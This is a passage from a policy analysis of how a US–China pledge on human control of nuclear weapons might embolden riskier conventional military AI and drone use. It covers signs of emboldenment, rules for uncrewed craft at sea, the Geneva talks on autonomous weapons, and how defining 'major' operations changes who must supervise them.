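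Faster software might also give leaders more time. If it recognises a missile launch three minutes sooner, the president has three more minutes to question the warning. Horowitz adds that armed forces want weapons that work and prefer to keep control of the most destructive ones. AI is hard to validate, which has already slowed its adoption in critical American systems. These are good reasons to doubt that a nuclear state would remove all its warning officers, but they do less to rule out overconfidence among the officers who remain.

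Horowitz expects early enthusiasm for AI to make people rely on systems that do not yet work well. Later they may distrust systems that have become reliable. Training could shorten both periods, but an officer who learned to distrust an old system might still ignore a correct warning from its replacement.

A country can make some improvements without a rival's agreement. Breaking Defense (2024) describes a CNAS and Hoover Institution tabletop game about encounters between American and Chinese uncrewed vehicles. Participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their own vehicles even if China refused to join or broke its promise. A drone boat that keeps a safe distance is less likely to hit a frigate, whatever rules the frigate follows.

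The calming effect is most plausible in a small incident, where an uncrewed vehicle can be attacked without anyone dying and there is time to check what happened. It is weaker once a war has begun. A drone watching a missile base may reassure its owner in peacetime that the launchers have not moved, but during a war it may convince the other side that an attack on them is coming. Surveillance that reassures the United States could therefore make a government with a small nuclear arsenal more willing to automate its warning systems or give launch authority to commanders in the field.

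## Signs of emboldenment and ways to draft against it

Military AI was already spreading before the Lima meeting, so growth alone is not evidence that the pledge made anyone bolder. Weaver (2026) reports in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that in June the president told the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, which could explain much of the recent American growth. Evidence of emboldenment must be something that the pledge would cause but cheaper drones or a presidential order would not.

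### What to look for

Four observations come closest. One of them concerns rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may use weapons.

| Sign | Who could see it | What could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Officials cite the pledge to justify conventional uses of AI | Legislators and journalists | Officials may have already decided and want a good argument |
| Rules of engagement become looser after the pledge | Officers, and legislators with security clearance | A new government or a new weapon can also change the rules |
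| Deployments become riskier near the other party but not elsewhere | The two navies | A dispute over Taiwan may have drawn more ships there |
| Internal safety review declines | Auditors, testing staff and whistleblowers | A reorganisation may have moved the reviews |

Public references to the pledge are the easiest sign of emboldenment to find, but also the weakest. A minister who tells a committee that autonomous boats are acceptable because humans control the nuclear weapons may only be seeking funding. A planner's internal memo citing the pledge, written before an operation was approved, would be much better evidence, especially if the same planner had rejected the same operation before November 2024 because of nuclear risk. Members of Congress can ask for such records, and senators were already working on rules for AI and autonomous weapons in the summer of 2026, according to the Arms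 Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). China has no comparable public oversight, so a lack of Chinese evidence would not show that Chinese commanders had stayed cautious.

CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) lists the rules programmed into uncrewed craft among the things outsiders cannot readily verify, along with whether a craft is autonomous or remotely controlled. If an uncrewed American boat stops turning away from Chinese frigates, a Chinese captain can't tell whether its rules changed or a sensor failed. People with access to the rules should check which ones changed. If the United States has become emboldened, it would loosen rules meant to avoid escalation with China, such as a minimum distance from Chinese missile submarines. General enthusiasm for AI would also lead it to loosen rules unrelated to China.

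Deployments allow a better test, because American operations near Chinese ships can be compared with those near Russian ships. Russia also has nuclear weapons but took no part in the Lima statement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American drone boats made 100 close approaches to Chinese warships in the year before the pledge and 180 in the year after, while approaches to Russian warships rose from 50 to 75. If growth in the fleet explains the 50% rise near Russian ships, it would also explain a rise from 100 to 150 near Chinese ships. The other 30 approaches need a different explanation, which could be the pledge or a large Chinese exercise. It would help to know whether the boats also passed closer to Chinese ships than before.

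The U.S. and Chinese navies have the best records. *China, US militaries highlight value of good communication* (Jiang, 2026) reports that their officers met in Hawaii in late May 2026 and assessed how the rules for air and sea encounters had worked since their 2025 meeting. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) describes this working group as semi-annual. The command sent people from the Pacific Fleet, the Pacific Air Forces and the Coast Guard. But each navy has a motive to blame the other, and the earlier record is thin because the talks had only recently resumed when Biden and Xi met in Lima. Small uncrewed craft are also hard to count, and a navy that improved its sensors would record more approaches even if the real number had not changed.

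A decline in safety reviews is the easiest sign to misread. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the creation of a new manager for uncrewed systems. If reviews move to that office, the old offices will show a decline that is not evidence of emboldenment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and a narrower definition could also take a system out of review without anyone deciding that it was safe. An auditor could look for cases where staff still test the software as thoroughly as before but no longer ask how China might react to it. This pattern would point more specifically to emboldenment, because a government in a hurry would probably cut both.

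### A wider promise of human control

The most direct way to draft against emboldenment is to extend the promise of human control to warning and targeting. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (CNAS, 2026), by Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, recommends that working-level experts settle what human control of nuclear weapons requires in practice, and that the two governments also discuss conventional weapons. A draft could, for example, require a person to check every missile warning against a second source and to approve every target.

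Such a promise would cover mistaken information, which is probably a greater danger than automated launch. Leaders might still feel safer and take more risks, but they would have better reason to feel safer. But neither side could verify the other's compliance, and a second check takes time that a president may not have. Stokes and Remler expect critics to object that an agreement would bind the United States more than China, and acknowledge China's poor record on a 2015 cybersecurity deal. They reply that the United States already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can promote responsible behaviour without constraining American forces. This addresses the worry about American capabilities better than the worry about Chinese compliance.

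"Targeting" is also hard to define. In September 2026 a UN expert group agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari points out that in a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a separate craft may fire, and these roles can change from one engagement to the next (*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). A promise of human control over targeting would have to specify at which of these steps a human decides.

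### Rules for drones at sea and in the air

Conduct rules are less ambitious and more likely to work. In *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, finds that the definitions in the 2014 memorandum on encounters between the two countries' ships and aircraft appear to exclude uncrewed warships. Under the memorandum, commanders should not shine lights at a ship's bridge or lasers at its crew, but it does not mention blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link.

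Shugart offers three ways to fill these gaps. The United States could declare on its own that it will apply the existing rules to its uncrewed craft. The two governments could slightly amend the rules to cover these craft explicitly. Or they could negotiate a fuller agreement that keeps nuclear weapons off uncrewed craft, provides a signal for a craft that has gone out of control, and defines areas where only unarmed craft may operate.

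These rules would restrain the acts that the stability–instability paradox predicts, and the other side could often see a violation. CNAS considers it possible to verify a craft's position, speed, markings and radio broadcasts, and sometimes its weapons. The model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which also dealt with behaviour that crews could photograph.

Rules of this kind have limits. India and China had several agreements to reduce border tension, but their troops still fought deadly clashes from 2020. The agreements may have kept the death toll down, since the troops used fists and clubs instead of firearms. A violation can also make matters worse if the other side treats it as grounds for escalation. Shugart would let either government suspend most of the rules at any time, which makes them easier to accept but less useful in a crisis. It also makes them less likely to embolden anyone,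 because commanders have little reason to rely on rules that could be suspended so easily.

Very strict rules might remove a milder way for governments to confront each other. Like Lin-Greenberg, Shugart suggests that drones may make clashes more frequent but less severe, and calls this a potential stability–instability paradox for uncrewed systems. If the rules barred a government from jamming a drone, it might send a crewed ship to block it instead.

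Participants in unofficial talks on military AI discussed which targets should be off limits to AI weapons, according to the South China Morning Post. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) describes the three day-long meetings, held in Beijing, in Munich and then online, which the Chinese diplomat Fu Ying and the retired American general John Allen helped to lead. Putting early-warning satellites on a list of protected targets would address one of the likelier routes to nuclear use, an attack on equipment that conventional and nuclear forces share. But an enemy would also learn from the list which equipment mattered most, and a government might place ordinary command posts next to protected equipment.

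Drafters also lack an agreed way to decide which danger deserves a rule first. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao quotes an American participant in a later dialogue who found no accepted method for estimating the likelihood of any kind of AI-powered military crisis. Xiao adds that confidence-building measures have to overcome the security dilemma, in which each side's precautions look threatening to the other. Shugart expects that even an American declaration of good conduct might make China suspicious, because the United States would be moving first.

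### What silence means, and the decision in Geneva

A much simpler change would be to add the sentence "This statement does not authorise any military use of AI that it does not mention." A military lawyer could then no longer read the presidents' silence as permission. The added sentence would take almost no effort to implement, but it would not specify how close a drone may fly. Governments might also hesitate to sign it because it could seem to imply further restrictions, or might sign it instead of accepting a real rule.

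Negotiators fight over single words. On 21 November 2026, two days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, meeting in Geneva, gave an expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they postponed the decision on whether it will be binding. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the text changed on the last night of bargaining. At about two in the morning, the draft required states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

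The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Campaigners cited by JURIST counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

Until the experts finish, a government could claim that the lack of a new rule leaves it free to act. An American–Chinese statement that the lack of a rule does not imply permission would make that claim harder for those two governments. They may accept nothing stronger. In a piece with colleagues, Bresnick judges that binding mutual regulations are "currently off the table". At a 2026 summit on military AI, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that neither the United States nor China signed.

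Even a binding treaty might not cover most encounters at sea. If it kept the description from September, which requires the ability to kill, it would probably leave out an unarmed boat that follows a frigate. The two navies would still need their own rules for such boats.

### The incident channel and deliberate uncertainty

Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* distinguishes governance measures, meant to make AI-powered military crises less likely, from preparedness measures, meant to reduce the consequences of those crises. The new channel for AI incidents is mainly a preparedness measure. Preparedness measures may be more likely than governance measures to embolden people, because a commander who expects to settle a collision by phone has less reason to avoid the collision.

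A pledge linked to the channel could require a government to report within an hour if one of its drones causes a collision. This would help the other side tell an accident from an attack, which Stokes and Remler consider one of the main purposes of talks. But Shugart writes that Chinese officials tend to treat military links as a reward for good behaviour. If China closed the channel in protest, it might say the pledge had lapsed too. The pledge should therefore state that it remains in force even when the channel is not working.

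The opposite approach is to reassure the other side less. Following the logic of coupling, a government could keep its response to drones near its nuclear forces unclear, so that its rival keeps them away. China may already do something similar, since Shugart thinks its officials deliberately make American operations near China seem riskier. But uncertainty can frighten a rival into acting first, particularly if the rival suspects that a machine could launch missiles.

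Drafters can avoid much of this drawback by specifying who decides on nuclear use without indicating what that person would decide. The Lima statement already does this, so a commander who feared a deliberate nuclear response has no less reason to be cautious.

### Two meanings of "major"

The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, depends heavily on the meaning of "major". American and Chinese experts in the unofficial dialogue have faced similar problems with AI terms. Brookings explains that the two teams decided to build parallel glossaries because each needed to know exactly what the other meant. "Major" would be a good term to add.

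Suppose one draft defines a major operation by size, as any that uses more than 500 people or 50 armed craft. Another defines it by risk, as any that comes within five nautical miles of the other side's warships or interferes with its nuclear forces or warning systems. An American commander is considering three plans.

| Plan | Defined by size | Defined by risk |
|---|---|---|
| Six unarmed boats follow a Chinese frigate at a distance of one mile | Not major | Major |
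| Software jams a Chinese early-warning radar | Not major | Major |
| Sixty armed drones train off California | Major | Not major |

Under the first definition, the understanding requires a human only for the exercise off California, the least dangerous of the three. The commander might conclude that the presidents had allowed the other two plans. The commander could even avoid the rule in California by sending two groups of thirty drones. The sentence about silence would weaken the conclusion that the other plans were allowed, but it would not put an officer in charge of the boats.

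Under the second definition, the commander needs an officer to supervise the approach to the frigate. If four officers are available and each can supervise two boats, at most eight boats can approach Chinese ships at once. This limits the danger even if the pledge has made the commander bolder.

Under the second definition, a Chinese frigate could turn a distant patrol into a major operation by sailing towards it, then jam the link between the boats and their officers. The text would need to say what a boat does when it loses contact, and turning away is probably safest. It would also have to treat each approach as a new launch. Otherwise, an officer who sent the boats out on Monday would count as the human involved in whatever they did on Thursday.

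The frigate's crew could measure the distance to the boats but not see whether an officer was supervising them. A rule that the boats must stay at least two miles away, whoever or whatever is steering, would be much easier to check.
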